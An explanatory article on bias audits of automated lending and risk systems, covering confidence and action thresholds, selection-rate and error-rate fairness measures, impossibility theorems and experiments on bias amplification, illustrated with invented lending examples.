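# Bias audits of autonomous decision systems and how their findings set confidence thresholds

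## What a bias audit measures and what a confidence threshold does

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and whose benefit claim needs a closer look. A bias audit is a structured test of whether such a system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors usually compare protected groups, which are defined by traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Some of these systems act without human review, but often only when their confidence reaches a set level, called a confidence threshold. A person decides the remaining cases. Audit findings bear on this threshold because a system that is wrong about one group more often than its confidence implies may need to refer more cases to a person.

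Suppose a bank uses a lending agent, an AI system that is built on a language model and makes loan decisions itself. The agent assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and approves 500 from A and 350 from B. Whether this amounts to bias depends on what the auditor measures.

### Score, decision and confidence

The agent summarises each application in a single number, the score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* describes the usual textbook case, in which the score is the estimated probability of some event and the cut-off is 0.5. If the event is repayment, applicants with scores of 0.97 and 0.55 get the loan, and an applicant with a score of 0.08 does not.

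Confidence is the probability that the decision is right, whether the decision is to approve or refuse. It is 97% for the applicant at 0.97 and 55% for the applicant at 0.55. It is 92% for the refused applicant, because someone with an 8% chance of repaying has a 92% chance of defaulting.

The action threshold is the minimum confidence at which the system may act without a person's review. With a threshold of 90%, the agent may approve the applicant at 0.97 and refuse the one at 0.08, while the applicant at 0.55 goes to a loan officer. Handing a case to a person is called deferral or abstention, and the share of cases the system decides itself is its coverage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, expresses this in symbols. The system keeps case X if its confidence c(X) ≥ t, where t is the threshold,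 and sends the case to review if c(X) < t. Coverage is the probability that the system keeps a case, so raising t either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea of a confidence threshold to Chow's "reject option" of 1970 and to later work on the trade-off between coverage and risk. A system that answers fewer cases can usually get a larger share of its answers right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents. The agent estimates the probability that its prediction is right, acts if the estimate reaches the threshold, and otherwise escalates to the person who delegated the task. Most agents don't announce this decision, but each time one calls a tool or commits a change, it has in effect chosen to act rather than ask. Where the threshold should sit depends on how much harm errors cause and how much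 effort reviews take.

### The decision cut-off and the action threshold

People often confuse the two thresholds in the lending example, partly because both are numbers between 0 and 1 and both are called "thresholds". The decision cut-off determines who gets a loan, while the action threshold determines who makes that decision.

If the bank raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, the applicant at 0.55 is refused instead of approved. If the bank instead raises the action threshold from 90% to 95%, the agent's assessment of every applicant stays the same, but the refusal at 92% confidence now goes to the loan officer. The officer may reach a different decision, so changing the action threshold can still alter who gets credit, but the effect depends on the officer's judgment and is harder to predict.

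A single confidence threshold for action sets two limits on the score. With a 90% threshold, the agent decides cases that score at least 0.90 or at most 0.10. It defers those in between, a range that includes the cut-off between the two decisions. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats the problem as a choice of two thresholds with human review between them. Lenders used this arrangement long before AI agents. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a US bank supervisor's guidance for its examiners, defines the cut-off score as the point below which the bank extends no credit. It adds that some banks also have "cut-off bands", ranges of scores in which a person reviews the application further. A bank chooses its cut-off by weighing approvals against losses, and may use different cut-offs for different populations.

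According to the same guidance, most credit scores only rank people by risk. A FICO score, the best-known American credit score, runs from 300 to 850, and a score of 700 does not by itself imply any particular chance of repayment. To get a probability, a lender has to compare past scores with what borrowers did, which the FDIC calls calibration. The odds for a given score differ from bank to bank. If a bank's rules let a system "act alone above 90%" without this step, that threshold does not correspond to any known probability.

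### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure for an auditor is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. With selection rates of 50% for group A and 35% for group B, group B's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. New York City's rules on hiring software use this ratio. According to *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, the independent auditor must compute it from selection rates or, for tools that produce scores, from scoring rates.

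The usual benchmark for the ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8, and the lending agent falls below it. The figure comes from employment law, where four US agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies it to the selection rate of "any race, sex, or ethnic group". *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that it is a rule of thumb. The agencies meant it to focus their attention on serious discrepancies, and courts have generally declined to treat it as the test of discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding against an employer. The rule is also losing official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White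 House for review.

The rule measures the size of a gap but ignores how easily chance could have produced it, as Raghavan and Kim show with two firms. Each hires 30% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule in the opposite direction. The gap that chance alone would produce is the audit's noise floor, which is higher when groups are small. The lending agent had 1,000 applicants in each group, so its noise floor is low. Its gap is nearly seven times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

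Some auditors subtract one group's rate from another's instead of dividing them. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) use the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group's rate minus the lowest. For the lending agent, it is 15 percentage points. The choice of measure can matter a good deal, because an agent that approved only 50 of the 1,000 applicants from A and 35 of the 1,000 from B would have the same impact ratio of 0.70 but a difference of only 1.5 points.

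### Errors, calibration and coverage

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. Suppose the agent predicts default and refuses the applicants it expects to default. A false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but whom the agent refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would have repaid that the agent refuses. A false negative is an applicant who gets the loan and defaults, and the false negative rate is the share of applicants who would default that the agent approves. The counts below are invented, but they match the approval totals given earlier.

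| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay: refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would default: approved | 20 | 30 |
| Would default: refused | 380 | 570 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 96% | 91% |

An auditor who compares error rates across the 2,000 decisions finds no difference between the groups, but the same decisions fail the four-fifths rule. The share of approvals that end in repayment is also lower for group B, whose approved borrowers default more than twice as often as group A's. These results differ because 600 people in group A would repay and only 400 in group B would. Mathematicians have proved that, except in special cases, such conflicts are unavoidable when the underlying rates differ.

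*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates, and the developer answered that the tool met a different standard, calibration across groups. Each side could back its claim with the same data, so an audit that does not name its measure in advance could support either verdict.

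In real lending, the second row of the table is also the hardest to fill, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Lenders instead rely on what the FDIC calls reject inferencing, a set of assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. Auditors can calculate a selection rate from just the decisions and the applicants' groups, but a false positive rate depends partly on those assumptions.

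An audit of calibration within groups tests whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy in each group. Decisions marked as 90% certain should be right about 90% of the time. Suppose the agent marks 100 decisions in each group as 90% certain, and 90 are right in group A but 84 in group B. The pooled accuracy of 87% looks tolerable, but an agent with a 90% action threshold would make all these decisions on its own, and in group B it would be wrong 16 times in 100 when the bank expected 10.

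Coverage can differ between groups too. If the agent reaches 90% confidence for 600 applicants in A and 500 in B, its overall coverage is 55%, but 50% of group B waits for a loan officer, compared with 40% of group A. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classifiers, applies one threshold to everyone, then computes each group's coverage and its error rate on the cases answered. It withholds a group's error rate when the system answered fewer than 25 of that group's images. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the audit can lack error rates for the very groups the system mostly defers. Those groups are likely to be small. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that a system with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness methods are meant to protect. Deferral may give these applicants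 a more careful review or only a longer wait, depending on the reviewers.

### What an audit can change

An audit result can change whether anyone uses the system, which decisions it may make, and how confident it must be before making them.

Withdrawing the system is the most drastic response. *Statement 6* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government AI tells agencies to document any bias that led them to decommission a model or system. A system can also lose its autonomy because no threshold is acceptable. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, the operator sets limits on loss and review effort in advance, then looks for a threshold that meets them all. If none does, the system does not qualify to work alone, and the operator may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

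An agent's autonomy can also be limited by the kind of decision, regardless of its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Under this rule, an agent that is 99% sure must still escalate before taking an irreversible action. In the lending example, 480 of group A's 500 approvals were right but only 380 of its 500 refusals, so the bank might similarly let the agent approve loans on its own but have an officer review every refusal.

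*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, estimates how much automation would remain if a system could act only where at least one rule had passed an audit. The study's models had learned rules that determined what to do with 20,181 kidneys. Under this hypothetical policy, 17,471 of these kidneys (86.6%) would stay eligible for automated decisions, and people would decide the other 2,710. Nearly all of the deferred cases had no usable rules left after the audit; in 13, the rules conflicted.

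The remaining option is to move the action threshold. In the lending example, the bank might raise it from 90% to 95%, accept lower coverage, and check again whether group B's decisions are as reliable as the new threshold implies. The Australian standard calls for bias mitigation thresholds that agencies can reconfigure after deployment, but it doesn't specify how to choose them. There are few published cases in which an audit set an action threshold.

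### Who audits, and with what access

Writers on auditing sort access by what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and study the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, and white-box access the full model. Training data, documentation and logs form a further category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) draws the lines differently and counts logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions as grey-box, because a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds these and not the model itself. Applied to the bank, the usual positions are roughly these:

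| Auditor | Usual access | What it allows in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Model, training data, internal tests | Tracing a gap back to the data or the training |
| Bank that deploys it | Applications, prompts, logs, decisions, later repayments | Selection rates for all applicants, and outcomes for approved ones |
| Hired auditor | Documents and data that the client supplies, controlled testing | The same measures, as far as the client's data allow |
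| Regulator | Documents and logs; sometimes the model, sometimes only outputs | Checking the bank's figures against its records |
| Outside researcher | Inputs and outputs | Responses to invented applications |

Regulators' level of access is the least settled. Vadlamani and colleagues classify regulators as having grey-box or white-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the external regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Regulators differ in their legal powers and in their willingness to use them.

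Auditors with more access to a system tend to be less independent of its developer. The developer's own team sees the most, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Independent researchers usually depend on what the audited organisation chooses to release. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, under three levels of data access. They found that even for simple comparisons between groups, common ways of trimming or anonymising individual records could raise the auditor's error enough to make the assessment unreliable.

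More access to the model itself may not help much with this problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups' average predictions, then trained simulated auditors to estimate those gaps. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the auditor's own model, and whether the auditor saw only predictions or also the classifier's inner layers. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the inner layers did. The classifiers were tiny and their data synthetic, so the result may not hold for a lending agent. It also concerns a gap in predictions, which an auditor can estimate without knowing any outcomes. To estimate the lending agent's false positive rate, an auditor would still need evidence about the applicants the bank turned away.

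## What has been proved about fairness measures and decision cut-offs

The lending agent could not pass every fairness test at once, even if an auditor knew how every refused applicant would have behaved. Several common tests conflict mathematically when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who have the predicted trait. In the lending example, the trait is default, and the base rate is 40% in group A and 60% in group B.

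### Error rates and predictive values

One conflict involves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have the trait. Let p be a group's base rate, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the system flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the trait gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

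FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
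| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Redesigning the system cannot close this gap while the other three quantities stay fixed. The identity holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a person's, if the records identify who really had the trait. The rates can all match only if the base rates are equal or the system never flags anyone wrongly. In the Florida records that Chouldechova used to study COMPAS, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal predictive values for the two groups meant unequal error rates.

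A designer therefore has to let at least one of the three measures differ between groups. If that measure is the false negative rate, the system may miss many more people with the trait. To cut the false positive rate in the first column from 20% to 5% at the same PPV, the system could catch only 100 of the 500 people with the trait, which would raise its false negative rate from 20% to 80%. Chouldechova suggests that unequal predictive values may be the better choice in some cases. The lending agent's error rates match across groups, but its predictive values differ: 76% of the applicants it refused in group A would have defaulted, compared with 88% in group B. If the bank required 76% in both groups and still caught 95% of defaulters, group B's false positive rate would rise from 20% to 45%.

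Equal error rates also conflict with equal selection rates. The lending agent failed the four-fifths rule despite its equal error rates, because a larger share of group A would repay. Any lender that approves future repayers more often than future defaulters, at the same rates in each group, will approve a larger share of the group with the higher repayment rate. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore urges auditors to examine base rates before they rely on equal selection rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration within groups are incompatible when base rates differ.

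### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns decisions at a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. In their model, a procedure sorts people into bins according to their known features and gives each bin a score, which serves as the probability that someone in it has the trait. They ask for three things:

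- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the trait receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The model assumes that the procedure has the true share of people with the trait for every combination of features. This makes the result stronger, because a real system has to estimate those shares. The theorem also applies to loan officers who score applications by hand.

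The proof starts from the fact that the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of people with the trait, because 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have it, and likewise for every other score. If p is the group's base rate, x the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranged, this is x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, but the right-hand side differs when the base rates do. The conditions can then all hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With y = 0.8, a base rate of 50% gives x = 0.2 and a base rate of 20% gives x = 0.05, as in the table.

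Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) worked out how large the departures from the conditions must be. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. A weighted sum of the three departures then equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups. That measure is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

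In the example above, the group with the 50% base rate makes up 71% of people with the trait and 38% of those without it, a difference of 0.33. If the mean squared error is 0.15, the departures must sum to about 0.05. Halving the error would halve that total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. Departures in opposite directions can cancel, so individual departures may be large even when the total is small. Elzayn and Goldin also give an example in which all the conditions hold for an outcome that can take many values. The impossibility therefore does not necessarily extend to predictions such as how much a borrower will repay.

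Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at one particular cut-off. Suppose a system flags 80% of people with a trait and 10% of people without it, in each of two groups. In the first group, 50% of people have the trait, so 89% of flagged people and 18% of unflagged people have it. In the second, 20% of people have the trait, and the figures are 67% and 5%. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 50% reproduces the original flags. The method works only if predictions are accurate enough in both groups to put the flagged scores above the cut-off and the others below it.

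The predictive values still differ, which matters if the system also has an action threshold. At an action threshold of 80%, the system could decide every case in the first group without a human, but a human would have to decide the cases of all 240 flagged people in the second. Equalising error rates at the decision cut-off can therefore leave the groups with very different coverage.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

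Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, take an existing score and change only the cut-offs. They define "equalized odds" as requiring false positive and false negative rates to match across groups. Their weaker standard, "equal opportunity", applies only to people with the good outcome, such as loan applicants who would repay. The same share of these applicants in each group must get a loan.

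Each cut-off gives a lender two rates: the share of future repayers it approves and the share of future defaulters it approves. As the lender relaxes the cut-off, both rates rise from 0% to 100% and trace the ROC curve. Each group has its own curve. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of future repayers in every group, such as 80%, and one fixed cut-off per group is enough. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, so the lender needs a point that the curves share. Sometimes the curves meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

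Randomising between two cut-offs can give two groups the same approval rates for repayers and for defaulters when no single cut-off can. Suppose one cut-off for group B approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The score predicts better in group A, where a cut-off that approved 20% of defaulters would approve 85% of repayers. No single cut-off for A matches B's rates, but a strict one approves 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and a lenient one approves 90% and 30%. If the lender tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each applicant in A, it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters on average. Applicants who pass both cut-offs always get a loan, while those who pass only the lenient one get a loan only if the coin selects that cut-off.

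The lender therefore ignores some of what it knows about group A. In general, equalized odds limits accuracy to what the score can achieve in the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, which is the one able to collect better data.

They estimated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting a fairness requirement, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They assumed a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, and compared its profit with the highest it could make with no fairness requirement.

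| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The most profitable policy also used a separate cut-off for each group, because default rates at the same credit score differed between groups.

### One cut-off for everyone

When a score gives the true risk, the most useful policy applies a single cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a harm of c. Detaining someone with risk r is then worth r − c on average, so a court should detain exactly those people whose risk is at least c, regardless of group. By the same reasoning, a bank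 that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default should lend whenever the chance of repayment is at least 80%.

They also proved that if the court must detain equal shares of each group, or have equal false positive rates, the best policy generally uses a different cut-off for each group. Such requirements therefore generally reduce utility on this measure. Using data from Broward County, Florida, with 30% of defendants detained under every policy, they estimated that equal false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and equal detention rates by 9%. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, calculated that equalizing false positive rates in the same county would change a single 25% cut-off to 17% for one group and 31% for the other. A defendant with a 20% risk would then be detained or released depending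 on race, which the law may forbid whatever the statistical merits.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hardt and colleagues find the best policy that satisfies a parity requirement, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues find the best policy without one. The single cut-off is optimal only if errors are equally harmful for everyone and only immediate harms count. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that these assumptions can fail. For example, detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which could justify a different cut-off.

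### Why unequal error rates do not prove unequal standards

A single cut-off usually produces different error rates for different groups, even when the risk estimates are accurate. The cut-off determines what happens to people at the margin, whose risk is close to it. A group's error rate also depends on people far from the margin, so it reflects the group's whole distribution of risk. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is 50% or more, and its estimates are accurate for two new groups of 1,000 applicants, C and D.

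| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risks | 500 people at 20%, 500 at 60% | 500 people at 10%, 500 at 70% |
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Would repay, but refused | 200 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 25% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 80% | 90% |

The groups have the same base rate, so the impossibility theorems don't apply, and the bank uses the same standard for both. Yet the false positive rates suggest that the bank is harder on group C. An "outcome test", which compares how often decisions succeed, suggests the opposite, because group D's borrowers repay more often, as they would if the bank had accepted only the strongest applicants from that group.

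This problem also arises in real data. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates the cut-offs and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that comparing decision rates after adjusting for differences between groups has another weakness, because it assumes the analyst has all the relevant variables. An auditor of an automated system may have an easier task, because the cut-off is written into the system and doesn't have to be inferred.

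Two groups' error rates can converge because a system has become less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants in the Florida data until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. The probability that the estimates ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance.

Equal cut-offs and calibrated scores do not prove fair treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores those records for white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but the official detains only the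 Black defendants with a risk of 40%.

Hardt and colleagues proved a more general limit on such audits. They constructed two cases with identical statistical relationships between score, group and outcome. In one, the score draws on group membership or a stand-in for it, and in the other it draws only on something directly relevant, such as income. No test that uses only the scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish them. To do so, an auditor would have to know what the inputs mean and how they relate to the outcome.

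### When the recorded outcome is biased

The defence of a single cut-off depends on measured risk matching real risk, but records can distort the outcome being predicted. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 30%. A system that learns from these records will rate the second group as riskier, and an audit that uses the same records can find it perfectly calibrated. If detection doesn't vary with risk within each group, a recorded risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 60% in the first group but only 40% in the second, so a single cut-off would hold the two groups to different standards.

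Corbett-Davies and Goel call error in the outcome a model learns from perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. It is harder to correct than bias in the inputs. If past drug arrests overstate one group's risk, a model that takes group membership into account can learn to give those arrests less weight, but only if the outcome it learns from is accurate. The size of the problem varies by field. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that arrests for violent crime are less racially skewed than drug arrests, and they point out that a missed payment is the very event a lender wants to predict. However, lenders observe missed payments only among the applicants they approve.

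Making the recorded base rates equal does not necessarily remove the bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using data from an audit study.

Even accurate data may measure the wrong outcome. The credit-score study counted default on any of a person's accounts. At a score of 620, a common cut-off, about 18% of people defaulted by this measure, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. A bank would need to decide which of these it wanted to predict before it could learn much from an error rate.

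### Which measure matters

A proof also cannot determine which measure should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends partly on what happens to people after the prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a further check, because missed cases never get that check. It emphasises false positives for detention, since each one is a person held who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

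An action threshold is closest to the clinical example, since both depend on calibration within groups. Calibration may not be the right test for the decision cut-off, where the bank may care more about how many creditworthy applicants it refuses. So the bank may need to audit the two thresholds by different measures.

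## Experiments on whether models amplify bias in their training data

A model amplifies bias when its predictions show a stronger link between group and outcome than its training data does. An auditor who finds a gap between groups may want to know whether the model copied it from the training data or added to it. To test for amplification, a team compares the link in the training data with the link in the model's predictions on similar cases.

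In the lending example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Suppose the agent learned from past loans with the same repayment rates, a gap of 20 percentage points. It approves 50% of A and 35% of B, which narrows the gap to 15 points but still fails the four-fifths rule. If it had approved 65% of A and 35% of B, it would have widened the gap to 30 points.

### The original measure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied two image-recognition models. One identified an activity and who was doing it, and the other listed the objects in a picture along with the gender of the person shown. For an activity or object o and a gender g, their bias score is

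b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that contain both, and the sum runs over all genders in the data, which had labels only for men and women. If b* is the score in the training data and b̃ the score in the predictions, then

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of activities or objects. The sum covers only pairs whose training score is above an even split, which is 0.5 for two genders.

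Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the model's predictions, so the bias score for women, which is their share of the people cooking, rose from 0.67 to 0.84. This increase of 0.17 was extreme. The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities and 0.036 across 66 objects, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Amplification tended to be larger where the training data was already lopsided. These models are now old, and the study matters mostly for the measure it introduced.

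A model trained only for accuracy can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data, partly because it does best by guessing the more common label whenever it is unsure. Suppose 66 of 100 cooking images show women, and the model can recognise the person's gender in half the images of women and half the images of men. It correctly labels 33 women and 17 men. For the other 50 images, "woman" is always the better guess, so it labels 83 images "woman". The model's 66% estimate for each unclear image may be accurate, because 66% of those images do show women, but the decision cut-off turns every such estimate into "woman".

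If the model left the 50 unclear images to a person, 33 of the 50 decisions it made itself would be "woman", the same 66% as in the data. So an action threshold can remove this kind of amplification from the decisions a system makes alone. This works only if the system's confidence is accurate and the unclear cases are equally common in both groups.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions for a whole batch of images, aiming to keep each activity's gender ratio within five percentage points of its ratio in the training data. On the test images, this cut mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method requires the whole batch, so a lender that decides applications one at a time could not apply it directly.

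### Which way the bias runs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. One is that it counts only positive links, so it can give very different scores to equally serious errors. In one of their examples, 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another are doing a task. A model that predicts nobody in the second group is doing it scores 0.2, while a model that predicts everyone in the first group is doing it scores 0.033, though each makes 10 errors.

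The measure also doesn't account for how common each group is. The dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, but men made up only 56% of the people in images with ovens, so ovens were linked to women. The measure counted ovens as linked to men because most people in those images were men. When the model exaggerated the link to women, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

The measure's third fault is that it mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards too often in images of men, or men too often in images of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the true labels and found that it predicted men too often. It predicted too few keyboards in images of men, so a team that tried to fix its object recognition would have worked on the wrong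 part of the model.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. For each group a and task t, it takes the change from the data to the predictions:

- Group influences predicted task: Δ = P(t predicted | a) − P(t | a)
- Task influences predicted group: Δ = P(a predicted | t) − P(a | t)

It reverses the sign of Δ for any pair that occurs together no more often than chance, then averages over all pairs. For the lending agent, Δ is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 for group A. For group B it is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, which becomes +0.05 because B is negatively linked to repayment. The average is −0.025, which is negative, so the agent dampened the bias. Only the first direction applies to this agent, because it doesn't predict anyone's group. *DPA* (2024), a later measure, keeps the same two directions but uses a separate model to estimate each link's strength.

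Wang and Russakovsky also trained models on images in which they had hidden the people. The influence of gender on predicted objects fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, while the influence of objects on predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The older measure combined the two and rose from 0.010 to 0.019, so it showed only an increase in bias.

Adjusting the decision cut-off can remove some amplification. The object model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were men. After Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for "man" so that these shares matched, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger reduction than Zhao and colleagues had achieved. The model still labelled every image, so this was a decision cut-off and not an action threshold.

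Their results also varied when they retrained the same model from a different random starting point. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, but fairness measures often did, and five runs of each of three model designs were too few to rank the designs by amplification. The noise floor of such a test therefore has to include variation between training runs. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported results without error bars.

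Low amplification is weak evidence of fairness, because a model can reproduce the bias in its training records without adding to it. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, yet its false positive rates differed widely by race at every realistic cut-off.

### What makes amplification larger or smaller

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created an artificial bias that they could adjust. They randomly split the categories of standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, then inverted some of the images. Inversion represented group membership because a model can easily detect it and it is unrelated to what the image shows. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They trained many models at each setting and scored them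 with the group-to-task measure.

Amplification was zero when the data had no bias, and generally grew with the bias until the data was almost completely biased. The smallest and largest models amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion, while large ones can learn the real pattern and also use inversion to become more confident. Amplification was also lowest at intermediate strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer may have to trade accuracy against amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also predicts that an intermediate penalty may work best, but it predicts less bias from larger models on a set of coloured digits.

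Once the training set was large enough, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, probably because the models had not learned the bias well enough to exaggerate it. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models were accurate mainly on images that fitted the stereotype. It then declined, but rose slightly near the end.

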